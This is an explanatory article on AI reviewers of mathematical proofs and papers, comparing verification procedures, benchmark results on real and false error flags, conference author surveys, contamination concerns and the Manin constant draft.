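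The three valid proofs it rejected all relied on conventions that specialists don't usually state. One needed a group to be linear, meaning that its elements can be written as matrices. Experts on that problem take this for granted, but the general definition doesn't guarantee it. The other two divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix, which the stated assumptions allowed to be zero, although in practice they never are. A journal referee would probably let all this pass, but an author could still use such a rejection to add a sentence stating the convention, which would help readers from outside the field.

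The comparison is harder to interpret because Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly judged all 21 proofs when Sun simply asked it to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps. Sun suspects that Gemini had learned from public discussion of the First Proof problems. That is plausible, but perhaps a stronger model didn't need the elaborate procedure.

### Critics with and without a memory

The program in *ProofCouncil* (July 2026) reviews a proof while another model call is still writing it, whereas the procedures above review a finished proof. GPT-5.5 Pro acts as both author and critic. The author revises the proof after each round of criticism and can query other models for advice or request a computation.

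A critic that remembers earlier rounds can check whether the author has dealt with its objections. But it may also become less likely to question an argument it has seen many times. The program therefore replaces the critic every three rounds, and a fresh critic still does the final audit.

The audit mattered on one of the ten First Proof problems the program attempted. The continuing critic accepted seven versions of the proof, and a fresh critic rejected every one. The human referees later judged the proof incomplete. This is good evidence that a critic's history can make it too lenient, though all seven cases come from a single problem. The fresh critic also lacked the author's working notes, so history may not be the only reason the two critics disagreed.

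Fresh critics didn't prevent every mistake. On another problem, the program accepted a proof that depended on a technical claim that the cited papers didn't support. When the developers later showed this proof to GPT-5.5 Pro again, it identified part of the weak point but recommended only minor revisions. It described the gap as substantial after reading a human solution, and agreed that the central claim was unproved after reading the referees' reports. The model could apparently follow the objection but hadn't recognised its seriousness without help.

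The critic also made the opposite mistake. On a third problem, it rejected the proof at every stage, although the referees thought the proof needed minor revisions at most.

A critic can also share the author's misunderstanding of the question. The developers tried the program on 30 open problems from researchers and got feedback on 21 of the results. In two cases, the program had correctly solved an easier problem than the one the researcher meant. A critic is unlikely to notice this, whether it is fresh or has a memory, because it reads the statement the same way the program did. A paper's author can reduce the risk by explaining in plain words what the main theorem is supposed to say.

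On First Proof, the program solved six of the nine problems for which it produced an answer, at about $350 each. GPT-5.5 Pro, queried once per problem, solved four of the nine at about $12 each. The developers didn't test GPT-5.5 Pro with 29 separate attempts per problem, which would have cost about the same as one run of the program. Choosing the best of those attempts would also have required a reliable reviewer.

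### Structure or extra computation?

All these procedures use far more computation than a single call, so any advantage they have might come simply from the extra computation. Only two of the projects tested this directly.

Nie and colleagues gave voting and OSVerify the same budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. With about 128,000 tokens per Putnam solution and at most 5% false alarms, voting caught 41.4% of the invalid solutions and OSVerify caught 86.2%. OSVerify had some advantage because the researchers could pick the best combination of splitting and voting for each budget after seeing the results. But the gap is large, and more votes had already stopped helping, so extra computation spent on repeated verdicts doesn't explain the gain for this model.

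Splitting the work into small pieces doesn't explain it either. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* tested a method that skipped the rewriting and used a separate call to judge each step of the original proof, with the full solution in view. This took about as many calls as checking the blocks. The method needed six runs, or about 56 calls per solution, to find as many wrong steps as the plain reviewer found in one call, although it raised fewer false objections. The results were even worse when each call saw only its own step and the problem.

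The separate check of each objection is the best-supported part of these designs. OSVerify is built around it, and the block-checking program failed without it. Nie and colleagues also added their validator to the block-checking program and tested the combination on *Hard2Verify*. With at most 5% false alarms, the combination caught 94.4% of the invalid solutions, while a vote among the program's verdicts caught 89.6%. With no false alarms allowed, the combination caught 92.6% and the vote caught none.

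It is less clear how much these procedures will matter as models improve. On a set of 35 papers, the block-checking program kept its advantage across three sizes of GPT-5.4, from the smallest to the largest. But Liu expects stronger models to make some parts of these programs unnecessary. Liu reports that Danus, an earlier program for proving theorems, limited stronger models, and thinks such models should get harder tasks instead of tiny steps. A procedure that helped an older model may therefore be worth testing again with a newer one.

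OSVerify is free to download. Liu estimates that checking a paper or proof takes one to five hours and uses less than a tenth of a subscriber's weekly allowance. An author can also apply its main idea by hand. For the 30-page draft from the first section, the author could attach the whole paper and ask for possible errors in one section at a time. The author would then take each serious objection to a fresh session, attach the paper again, and ask only whether the objection is real and, if so, whether the theorem still holds. If the objection includes a counterexample, the author should also ask the model to check that the counterexample satisfies every assumption of the claim.

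## How many real errors do AI reviewers find in papers, and how many false ones do they raise?

The strongest AI reviewers now find most of the known serious errors in research papers. GPT-6 Astra found 45 of 47 in a November 2026 test, while the best model in a different test in May 2025 found only about a fifth. Differences between the tests explain some of that rise. Researchers know much less about false objections, because most tests count only the known errors a reviewer finds and leave the rest of its report unscored.

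### Where the known errors come from

To score a reviewer, researchers need papers whose errors they already know. They have four main sources, and each favours certain kinds of error.

| Source | How researchers know about the error | Errors it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn papers | The author's notice names it | Fatal errors that fit in a sentence |
| Published corrections | The author admits it, often after a reader's complaint | Errors a reader can point to, such as a reused image |
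| Later versions of a preprint | The author changed the text | Mostly repairable errors, from authors who keep revising |
| Planted errors | The researchers inserted it | Errors that are easy to invent |

To build a test for AI reviewers, Zhang and Abernethy (2025), in *Reviewing Scientific Papers for Critical Problems With Reasoning LLMs*, started with 6,018 papers that their authors had withdrawn from arXiv because of critical errors. About a third of the withdrawal notices specified the error clearly, and many mentioned only "some mistakes". The researchers discarded the papers with vague notices, as well as those with errors that nobody could find from the paper alone, such as a bug in the code or a mistake in a cited result. That left 1,225 papers, about a fifth of the total, so a reviewer's score on them doesn't cover the errors that are hardest to identify.

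Planted errors avoid this loss, since researchers can insert as many as they like and know where each one is. But they may not resemble the mistakes that mathematicians make, which is why MathErrataBench, the 717-error test set from *K2-Horizon*, relies mainly on authors' own corrections.

Apart from planted errors, these tests include only errors that somebody had already found. They can't include errors that everyone has missed, which are the ones an author would most like to know about. If a reviewer finds one of those, the test either counts it as a false objection or gives no credit for it. Nearly all of these tests also lack correct papers, so they can't measure a false alarm rate.

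### The low scores of 2025

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) introduced a test called SPOT, with 91 errors in 83 papers from ten scientific fields. Son, Hong and colleagues took the errors from arXiv withdrawal notices and from PubPeer, a website where readers comment on published papers, and kept only those that the papers' own authors had acknowledged. Equations or proofs contained 37 of the errors, and 27 were duplicated images. Each model received the text and figures of a paper and had to list every error with its location.

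OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models. It found 21.1% of the known errors, but only 6.1% of its flags matched a known error. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, finding 10.1% of the errors with 3.1% of its flags correct, and no other model found more than 6% of the errors.

These figures understate how well o3 handled mathematics. Over four runs, it found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. The runs differed a lot, so a single report could easily miss an error that the same model would find on another run.

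The precision figure could be too low, because Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match their list of errors as false. To test this, they asked experts to check the models' objections to a few withdrawn papers in mathematics and materials science. The experts found only one real error that the list had missed, a wrong unit for a surface area, so nearly all the unmatched flags on those papers were false alarms.

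One of the mathematics papers, by Dan Petersen and Orsola Tommasi, studies spaces whose points are arrangements of other points. The authors withdrew it because of a gap in the core arguments for two theorems, which undermined most of the paper. Both o3 and Gemini objected only to Section 3, the one part the gap did not affect.

### The retest of June 2026

Jayaram and colleagues tested a newer model on SPOT a year later. They kept only the errors in equations and proofs from mathematics and computer science, 29 errors in 26 papers. They compared one call to Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google's Paper Assistant Tool, the pipeline that divides a paper among several reviewers, running on the same model.

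| Reviewer | Errors found | Detection rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16 of 29 | 55.2% | 37.5% to 71.6% |
| Paper Assistant Tool | 26 of 29 | 89.7% | 73.6% to 96.4% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples. They don't overlap, so the tool probably finds more errors than a single call, but they are wide, so how many more is uncertain.

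The false claim about dual Banach spaces described earlier, which the single call accepted and the tool refuted, shows how plausible such an error can look. The paper claimed that certain real-linear maps never increase size, even when applied to every entry of a matrix at once. A standard theorem says that any complex-linear map between the same spaces that doesn't increase size has this stronger property.

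The 55.2% is not directly comparable with the 21.1% from 2025, as Jayaram and colleagues acknowledge, although the retest's results table lists them together. The 21.1% covers all 91 errors, including the duplicated images. The grading also changed. In the original test, a flag had to give the right location as well as describe the same error. The new grader accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error, and one of the researchers checked every grade.

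A closer comparison is with o3's 62.6% on equations and proofs, although that figure came from four runs and covered all ten fields. This comparison suggests that the improvement in a single call may be smaller than it appears from the headline figures.

The retest also has no precision figure. A report that included the known error would get the same credit whether it raised three flags or sixty. Jayaram and colleagues argue that if arXiv had run one model call per submission, it would have caught more than half of these errors in advance. For that to happen, the author would also have had to recognise the correct flag among the others, and the retest didn't measure how hard that would be.

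### Errors that authors corrected later

MathErrataBench is larger and covers milder errors. A model receives the LaTeX source of a preprint and returns a list of errors, with the location, severity and explanation of each, and the kind of text affected, such as a formal result or a claim in the prose. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checks which of the paper's known errors are on the list. The benchmark has 717 known errors across 200 papers, and each of the 11 models reviewed each paper once.

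| Model | All errors found (of 717) | Serious errors found (of 47) | Errors found and labelled exactly | Papers with every known error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 77.4% | 95.7% | 42.0% | 46.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | 83.0% | 22.5% | 17.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 53.8% | 80.9% | 30.1% | 24.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51.9% | 78.7% | 26.4% | 16.5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.5% | 89.4% | 25.2% | 17.0% |
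| Kimi K3 | 48.8% | 68.1% | 26.5% | 17.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro-RL | 36.8% | 63.8% | 19.5% | 14.0% |
| K2-Horizon-375B | 35.7% | 55.3% | 15.5% | 12.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.5% | 57.4% | 13.8% | 9.5% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 30.7% | 57.4% | 15.8% | 8.5% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 21.6% | 53.2% | 9.6% | 6.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini-3.8-Flash ran at medium effort and the other models ran at their highest setting, so the ranking partly reflects the difference in effort. The judge also comes from the same company as the two GPT models in the table, and nobody has measured whether that helps them.

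Every model found a larger share of the serious errors than of the errors overall. But there were only 47 serious errors, so the 95% interval for Astra's score on them runs from about 86% to 99%.

Astra's lead is also partly due to how many flags it raised. It reported about 15 errors per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7, and extra flags carried no penalty. Over 200 papers, Astra raised about 3,000 flags for 555 known errors. If each known error took one flag, about 18% of Astra's flags matched something on the list. Claude Opus 5.5 found 386 known errors with at most seven flags per paper, so by the same calculation at least a quarter of its flags matched. Some of the unmatched flags must be right, since the list is deliberately incomplete, but an author would have to check them all.

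The models' severity ratings are not a reliable guide to which flags to check first. Depending on the model, only 41% to 56% of the errors it found had entirely correct labels, including severity. Some of the wrong labels were for the kind of text affected or the name of the result, which matter less.

### How often is a flag right?

None of these tests gives a reliable precision figure for a current model on mathematical papers. The existing evidence comes from older models, single proofs and short problems.

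Zhang and Abernethy had five models review 245 withdrawn papers, about half of them in mathematics. Each model could report up to five problems per paper. Two of the models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then judged whether each reported problem matched the withdrawal notice and whether it was real. The table counts a reported problem only when both judges agreed.

| Model | Known error found, from PDF | Known error found, from LaTeX | Precision, from PDF |
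|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 48.2% | 50.6% | 29.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.2% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.4% | 34.7% | 23.3% |
| o4-mini | 38.0% | 38.8% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% | 24.1% | 36.4% |

The same version of o3 had a precision of 6.1% on SPOT and 29.5% in this test. The two tests used different papers and different definitions of a correct flag. SPOT counted only errors on its list, while this test counted any flag that two models rated as correct. The 29.5% figure could be too high, because o3 was rating its own flags and may have repeated its own mistakes.

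The judges also disagreed widely on how often o3 found the known error, with Gemini putting the figure at 80.4% of the papers and o3 itself at 50.2%. In one case, the withdrawal notice attributed the error to equation 13, and a flag concerned an equation with no number. Gemini counted this as a match on the grounds that the equation was "extremely likely" to be number 13. Detection rates based on a single lenient judge are somewhat suspect.

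*SnapJudge* (Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra, 2026) reports a rare test that includes correct proofs. The paper is about recognising machine-written mathematics, but a side check measured how well GPT-5.6 Sol could tell flawed proofs from sound ones. The check used 17 proofs from withdrawn submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in which reviewers had identified a flaw, and 13 proofs that reviewers had described as correct. The model scored the worst problem in each proof from 0 to 10.

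With a cutoff of 5, the model rejected 12 of the 17 flawed proofs (71%) and 2 of the 13 correct ones (15%). The 95% intervals, roughly 47% to 87% for detection and 4% to 42% for false alarms, are too wide to distinguish a good reviewer from a mediocre one. Some labels may also be wrong, since a conference reviewer who calls a proof correct may not have checked every line. If these rates are accurate and 10 of every 100 proofs are flawed, about a third of the model's rejections would be correct.

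The request in this test is worth copying. It tells the model that every published proof has some imperfection, so finding one proves nothing, and asks how much work the worst one would take to fix. The model has to attempt the repair:

- If the gap needs one line, it must write the line.
- If the gap needs a new argument, it must explain why a short repair fails.
- If it considers the theorem false, it must give a counterexample to the theorem itself, because a counterexample to one step leaves open the possibility of another proof.

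The model must also quote the faulty passage exactly and assume that the rest of the paper supplies any missing definitions. Even with these instructions, the correct proofs averaged 4.2 and the flawed ones 7.1. On the scale in the request, a 3 or 4 means a real gap that a careful reader would fill in one line. A reviewer that rejected a proof for any gap would therefore probably reject many correct proofs.

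### Reviews of short problems

AI reviewers seem to do much better on short problems with a definite answer. The largest example is FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted to test language models. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. After a full human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* page reported in June that 42% of the 350 problems had errors. Epoch corrected 135 of them and removed 12.

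This is striking, given that experts had already vetted the problems, and it suggests that most of the early flags were right. But Epoch's announcements don't include the number of flags that human reviewers rejected, so outsiders can't calculate the precision. The detection rate is also uncertain. If all the May flags were right, they covered about 117 of the 147 faulty problems, or 80%, but the May figure counted only fatal errors, while the June figure may include milder ones.

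*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about a smaller collection of 100 research-level questions, in which an AI review flagged 16 possible mathematical issues. After discussions with the contributors, the organisers revised 12 questions, mostly in minor ways, and removed 3. If each change resulted from a separate flag, 15 of the 16 flags were useful.

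That review still missed some wrong answers. When the organisers later compared the official answers with the models' answers, contributors corrected four more. Three of the new answers matched GPT-5.5 Pro's, and the fourth differed from both the original answer and the model's.

A short problem with one answer is easier to check because a model can solve it from scratch and compare the answers. Most steps in a paper can't be checked this way, but an author whose theorem predicts a number could give a model the definitions without the theorem, ask it to compute a small case, and compare the result with the theorem's prediction.

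### Where false alarms come from

Some false alarms arise before the reviewer has begun to reason. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, describe one in their audit of ten results that OpenAI announced in August 2026. An early version of the audit objected that a lemma about quantum games had a condition the wrong way round. The condition in the manuscript involved this probability:

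P(W̄ᵢ | W_D)

The bar over the first *W* makes this a probability of failure. The software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, changing it to a probability of success. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which even had a counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

Son and colleagues also saw models report badly extracted formulas as mathematical errors in their pilot runs. They had GPT-4.1 correct the extracted text of each page against screenshots, then checked every page by hand. An author can avoid most of this trouble by giving the reviewer the LaTeX source. Bad extraction may also hide real errors. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported no problems in 65% of the withdrawn papers given as PDFs, and its detection rate more than doubled with LaTeX. Other models gained little or did slightly worse, perhaps because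 the LaTeX version left out the figures.

AI reviewers also raise false errors when they recall a theorem incorrectly. In the paper by Petersen and Tommasi, o3 wrongly claimed that one term in a formula from the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, a classical result, should not depend on a parameter ℓ. The expert who examined the objection noted that this use of the theorem is very rare online and that common sources may write the formula differently. Gemini's objection to the same paper had reasonable calculations but started from a false statement about a related object. Such mistakes are probably most common in specialised subjects, where the author knows things that few web pages explain.

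A reviewer may also overlook a fact from another part of the paper. In the materials science paper, o3 reported a contradiction between two concentrations of an acid, 0.2 and at most 0.016. The larger was the concentration before mixing and the smaller was the concentration in the final mixture, but the paper stated the smaller figure only once and didn't show the calculation connecting the two. A reviewer could raise the same kind of objection to a mathematical paper that rescales a constant between sections.

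Demands for routine detail are harder to classify because the proof often does skip a step, but one that any specialist could supply. Strict review requests make this problem worse, as in the tests by Naik and colleagues, and so do conventions that specialists leave unstated.

Outdated knowledge causes false alarms about references and dates. A model whose training ended before a cited preprint appeared may flag the reference as invented. Web search helps, as it did with Google's tool. An author who uses a model without web search can expect recent references to draw such objections, which are easy to dismiss.

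### What a false alarm costs

The harm a false alarm does depends mostly on whether the author can refute it. If a report has 15 flags and each takes 20 minutes to check, the author spends five hours on it. That may be worthwhile if one flag exposes a serious error. At o3's precision on SPOT, though, the author would check about 16 flags for each known error, and would presumably read the last few less carefully than the first.

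A false alarm does more damage when the author cannot refute it. An author who believes it may add an unnecessary hypothesis and so publish a weaker result, replace a sound argument with one that contains a real error, or hold back a correct paper for months.

Different models make many of the same mistakes, so if the objection is left unanswered, a referee or reader who later asks a model about the paper may get the same objection without knowing why it is wrong. If the objection comes from a natural misreading, a sentence of explanation in the paper can answer it for other readers. A public objection can also keep circulating after it has been refuted. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that any account still listing an error in the quantum lemma is out of date, and they keep a record of the withdrawn objection to explain what happened.

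An author can first compare the formula quoted in the flag with the one on the typeset page. If the quote is missing a bar, prime or minus sign, the author can dismiss the flag within seconds. If the quote is accurate, the author can ask the model for a specific case in which the step fails. The answer will either expose a misunderstanding or show that the objection is serious.

### Had the models already seen the answers?

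A model could do well on these tests by remembering that a paper was wrong, because the withdrawal notices, the corrected preprints and the reviews of the ICLR submissions are all public.

Son and colleagues tried to limit this by using only papers from 2024 onwards, which were too recent for some models of the time to have learned about. That protection is weaker for the retest, which used a model from 2026, because SPOT and its list of errors have been available to download since 2025. The Paper Assistant Tool's web search could also easily find a withdrawal notice. We therefore can't tell from the retest's scores which errors the tool worked out and which it remembered or looked up.

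Zhang and Abernethy turned off web search for this reason. The withdrawal notices could still have been in the training data, since all the papers were withdrawn by September 2024. They argue that a model is unlikely to memorise a single document, because training passes over an enormous amount of text only a few times. Their results fit that view, as the best model found the known error in only about half of the papers. But a vague association between a paper and a faulty lemma could have helped the models in some cases.

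MathErrataBench has a similar weakness. The models reviewed early versions of preprints whose corrected versions were already on arXiv, and some of those preprints date from 2024. A model trained on the corrected version might flag the difference without identifying why the original was wrong. A new draft has no corrected version, so detection rates on new drafts may be somewhat lower than these. A better test would use papers that appeared after the model's training ended and whose errors were discovered only after the review.

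### What reviewers still miss

MathErrataBench shows most clearly which errors current models miss. The table gives the share of each kind of error that the average model found.

| Kind of error | Found by the average model |
|---|---|
| Theorem stronger than its proof | 55% |
| Broken proof step | 53% |
| Missing or violated hypothesis | 44% |
| Faulty algorithm | 36% |
| Overclaim in the text | 35% |
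| Other false assertion | 32% |

The average model is much better at finding errors in formal results than in the surrounding prose. GPT-6 Astra does almost equally well on both, finding 79% of the errors in formal results, 77% in algorithms and 74% in prose. Weaker models may overlook errors in the prose partly because they report so few errors overall, though the data can't confirm this. An author who uses a weaker model should probably ask it separately whether the introduction overstates what the theorems prove.

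All 11 models together found 645 of the 717 errors. Of the 72 they missed, 57 were minor, 14 were moderate and 1, a claim in the prose, was serious. Astra, the strongest model, found 555 errors on its own, more than the 526 that the six open models found together.

Even Astra found every known error in only 92 of the 200 papers, so fixing everything it reported would still leave at least one known error in each of the other 108. But only 2 of the 162 errors it missed were serious.

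## What happened when mathematicians ran AI review on their own drafts?

Two computer science conferences offered authors a free AI review before the submission deadline, and more than nine in ten of those who answered a survey said they would use it again. At one conference about one in nine found an error in their theory that took over an hour to fix, and at the other more than one in three did. The errors in these papers weren't known in advance, as they were in the tests with known errors, so authors had to decide for themselves whether each flagged problem was real.

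### Two conference pilots

Both pilots used Google's Paper Assistant Tool, the pipeline that divides a paper among several reviewers. The first took place in November 2025 at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where most papers consist largely of proofs. Authors who opted in received a summary of their paper, a list of possible mistakes (often lemma by lemma) and a list of minor corrections. The second took place in January 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, and used a version that also criticised experiments. Both versions ran on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which is now an old model.

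Jayaram and colleagues give these results from the two surveys.

| Authors' answer | STOC (124 answers) | ICML (733 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
| Feedback very or mostly helpful | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| Paper became clearer or more readable | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| Feedback mostly or wholly grounded in fact | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Theory error that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |

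The 11.6% at STOC comes to about 14 authors. Not all of them had a serious error, because an easy repair can still take more than an hour. Jason Li of Carnegie Mellon University called one error easily fixable but needed two hours to write down the fix. Other errors were more serious. Vijay Vazirani of the University of California, Irvine, learned of a subtle but fatal bug in an algorithm and repaired it before the deadline. Another team had misapplied a tool for months without noticing, and had to change or add seven or eight pages. The authors were about to submit these drafts to a conference whose referees rarely check proofs in full.

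Jayaram and colleagues suggest that the rate was higher at ICML because it isn't a theory conference and its authors may write less rigorous proofs. That is plausible, but whether a repair passes the one-hour threshold also depends on who does it. A machine-learning researcher who seldom writes proofs may need an afternoon to fix a gap that a theorist would fix in twenty minutes.

The answers about grounding were less favourable. About 44% of the STOC authors did not consider the feedback even mostly grounded, yet nearly all of them would use the tool again. They apparently accept many false flags for a few good ones. We can't calculate the tool's precision from these answers, because each author rated a whole report and nobody counted flags. Some of the false flags were probably predictable. The organisers had warned in STOC's *Experimental Program* that the tool doesn't know folklore results,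 which specialists take for granted without citing a source, and might object to steps that use them.

*Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that the STOC authors could easily tell the useful comments from the invented ones because they were experts. This is probably true of most of them, but a survey can't detect the exceptions, because an author who believed a false objection and spent two hours repairing a sound proof would have reported that the tool had found a theory error.

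### Who answered the surveys?

The STOC pilot attracted more than enthusiasts. According to Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, authors had opted in for more than 80% of the papers submitted by the end of the pilot, though answering the survey was a separate choice.

Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report about 4,500 ICML papers in *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, so the 733 answers represent at most 16% of them. The two pilots covered just over 4,700 submissions, which leaves a few hundred for STOC and implies a much higher response rate there. Authors whose reviews exposed a fatal bug had reason to answer out of gratitude, while those who received a page of misreadings may not have bothered, or may have answered to complain. We don't know which effect was stronger. The people who built the tool also helped run the pilots and report the results, and some respondents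 may have been polite.

The results look worthwhile for a free review, even on a pessimistic assumption. If every STOC author with a theory error of this size answered the survey, the tool found such errors in roughly 5% of submissions. For ICML, the same assumption gives about 6% of the papers containing theory, if their authors answered at the same rate as everyone else.

One of the ICML figures is doubtful. In the retrospective, 73.3% of 869 respondents rated the feedback very or mostly helpful, but in the later paper the figure is 90.7% of 733. If everyone answered the question, that is 637 people in the larger group and 665 in the smaller one. Leaving out responses can't raise the count, so perhaps the researchers grouped the answers differently. The shares for using the tool again and for theory errors are the same in both accounts, which makes them easier to trust.

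Neither pilot had a comparison group, so the surveys can't show how many of these errors the authors would have found by spending an evening rereading their papers, or how many errors the tool missed.

### Fewer errors in the newest papers

If many authors now check their drafts with AI, the papers they post should contain fewer errors. A study from MathArena, a project that tests language models on mathematics, offers some evidence that they do contain fewer. Gehrunger, one of the researchers, summarises it in *AI reviews are the new normal*. In the study, GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems from arXiv papers and searched for an explicit counterexample to each. A further step verified the counterexamples and graded their severity.

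| Result of the search | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Edge case: a literal gap, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The rate of major errors fell sharply, but the new rate is based on only two papers with major errors out of 137. At the old rate, we would expect about eight, and would see two or fewer about 1% of the time. So the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval for the new rate of 0.4% to 5.2%. The evidence for a drop in minor errors is stronger, because 22 papers had them and we would expect about 42 at the old rate.

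Gehrunger thinks some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed what it found, which matches what colleagues have said in private. Gehrunger also suggests that newer papers contain more machine-written arguments, whose errors may be harder for a model to find.

An AI check can only remove errors from the drafts of authors who run one. The rate of minor errors fell by 47%, so if checks alone explain the fall, at least 47% of authors must have used one. This assumes that the checks were perfect, that nobody ran them before August, and that authors who use AI are as careful as those who don't. With realistic checks, the share would have to be higher. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in this period acknowledged some use of AI, and not all of those authors will have used it for checking. Many others presumably used AI without mentioning it, but the gap between the acknowledged share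 and 47% is wide enough to suggest that something else contributed.

Machine-written arguments could well be part of the explanation. If a GPT model wrote a lemma, another GPT model may overlook a mistake the first one made. Language models may also be good at tidying up theorem statements. A model that adds a missing "*n* ≥ 2" removes the easiest kind of counterexample without improving the proof. The older papers have also been public for longer, so GPT-6.1 Sol may have learned about some of their errors during training.

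Even if AI checks explain the whole drop, the newest papers may contain more errors than the search found. Authors who check their drafts with a model remove the errors that models can detect, so a search by a similar model finds little even if other errors remain. This makes 1.46% a poor estimate of the share of new papers that contain a major error. A better test would have specialists read a sample of new papers without knowing which authors had used an AI check.

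### Checks by individual mathematicians

An ordinary request to check a paper can find a wrong proof of a true theorem, which the MathArena search can't do because it looks for false theorems. Over a few months, Castillo-Ramirez used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas of personal interest. The AI flagged a mistake in five of them, and all five were real.

One flag was in a 2023 paper by Castillo-Ramirez and a former doctoral student, Ramón Ruiz-Medina, about transformations of a finite set that respect the action of a group of symmetries. Castillo-Ramirez had wondered for some time whether a subtle calculation in the last section was right. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol reported that the proof of Theorem 17 misdescribed the kernels of some of these transformations (roughly, which elements they send to the same place), and that the theorem still seemed to hold with the correct description.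 Ruiz-Medina had pointed out the same mistake a few months earlier, so both authors already knew about it, but they had not told the model. Some of the other flags were counterexamples to published theorems.

All five flags were correct, which is much better than the precision in the tests described earlier, though with so few flags the true figure could be as low as 57%. The AI also seems to have flagged errors sparingly. In the MathArena search, about 36% of the papers from before August had a minor or major error, and the same rate would give about 13 in a set of three dozen. Refereed papers should have fewer, but the AI probably missed some, and Castillo-Ramirez doesn't say how many.

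Alexis Akira Toda got a more discouraging result from asking Gemini, Claude, ChatGPT and a review tool called Refine to check four published economic theory papers, each with an error that Toda had helped identify or correct. ChatGPT Pro did best and occasionally constructed a counterexample, but no model located a true error without substantial human guidance, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026).

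Castillo-Ramirez and Toda measured different things, in different fields and perhaps with different models. Castillo-Ramirez counted how many of the flags were right, while Toda started with known errors and checked whether the models found them. A cautious reviewer can raise mostly correct objections and still miss many errors. An author checking a new draft can tell whether the objections are right but not how many errors were missed, and so may place too much trust in a reviewer whose objections are all correct.

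### The Manin constant draft

In *On the Manin Constant*, Chi, Liu and Nie (2026) prove a 1971 conjecture of Yuri Manin with a great deal of help from language models. Their draft passed twelve rounds of AI review, and it is unusually well documented because they published a history of how they used AI. The Manin constant compares two natural ways of measuring on an elliptic curve, one from the curve itself and one from a standard curve that covers it. Manin conjectured that the constant is always 1 or −1 for a particular curve in each family of related elliptic curves.

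The first problem was that the models proved the wrong theorem. On 3 October, Ping Nie, who had never studied number theory, asked ChatGPT-6 Pro and Claude Fable 5.1 to prove the conjecture. The models reported success, but the authors found that the proof showed only that the constant divides the degree of the covering map. If the degree is 12, for example, the constant could still be 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12, up to sign. Every step of such a proof can be correct, so a reviewer that checks only whether the proof is valid could approve it. Someone also has to compare the proved statement with the original conjecture.

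Zhuoni Chi then spent many rounds steering the models away from approaches that weren't working. A suggestion to look at global properties of the curve, such as its rational points, led to a proof that the constant divides 2. Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, reported in two separate reviews that this proof was correct. More prompting gave the full result. Nie heard that a 22-page proof with a new idea existed, but did not see it. Given that hint in a fresh session, Nie's agents found a cleaner argument, which became the basis of the paper.

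Chi ran twelve independent checks on this output, using Codex with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. All twelve reported no mistakes. Shurui Liu, who also worked on OSVerify, then ran it on the draft with the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OSVerify found a false claim and suggested a fix for the three places the claim affected. Nie and colleagues add that human review had missed the mistake too.

The mistaken claim was that a certain power series has rational coefficients for every elliptic curve over the *p*-adic numbers, a number system that contains the rationals. The equation of such a curve can have coefficients that aren't rational, and these can carry over to the series. The mistake is easy to make, because it is natural to expect a rational series when the equation has rational coefficients. The error was probably minor, since the main theorems survived the repair. The twelve clean reports didn't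 mention it, but that looks a little less bad because a reviewer that misses a minor error might still have caught a fatal one.

### Was it the procedure or the model?

In the K2 Team's test, GPT-5.6 Sol was a weaker reviewer than GPT-6 Astra. OSVerify's procedure may have made the difference, since it searches a draft piece by piece and checks each proposed error separately, but this case does not establish that. It does show that a stronger model and many repetitions do not guarantee that errors will be found, and that an author with several clean reports may learn more from a different kind of review than from another round of the same kind.

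But the model changed along with the procedure. Weaker models often find errors that a stronger one misses, even without a special procedure. In the K2 Team's test, the ten other models together found 90 errors that Astra missed. So GPT-5.6 Sol might have caught the false claim in an ordinary review, which Chi and colleagues don't report trying.

The amount of computation probably differed as well, since OSVerify makes so many model calls that one run could easily use more than all twelve checks combined. Chi and colleagues ran OSVerify at a very high effort setting but don't give the effort setting or the wording for the twelve checks, so we can't tell how thorough those checks were.

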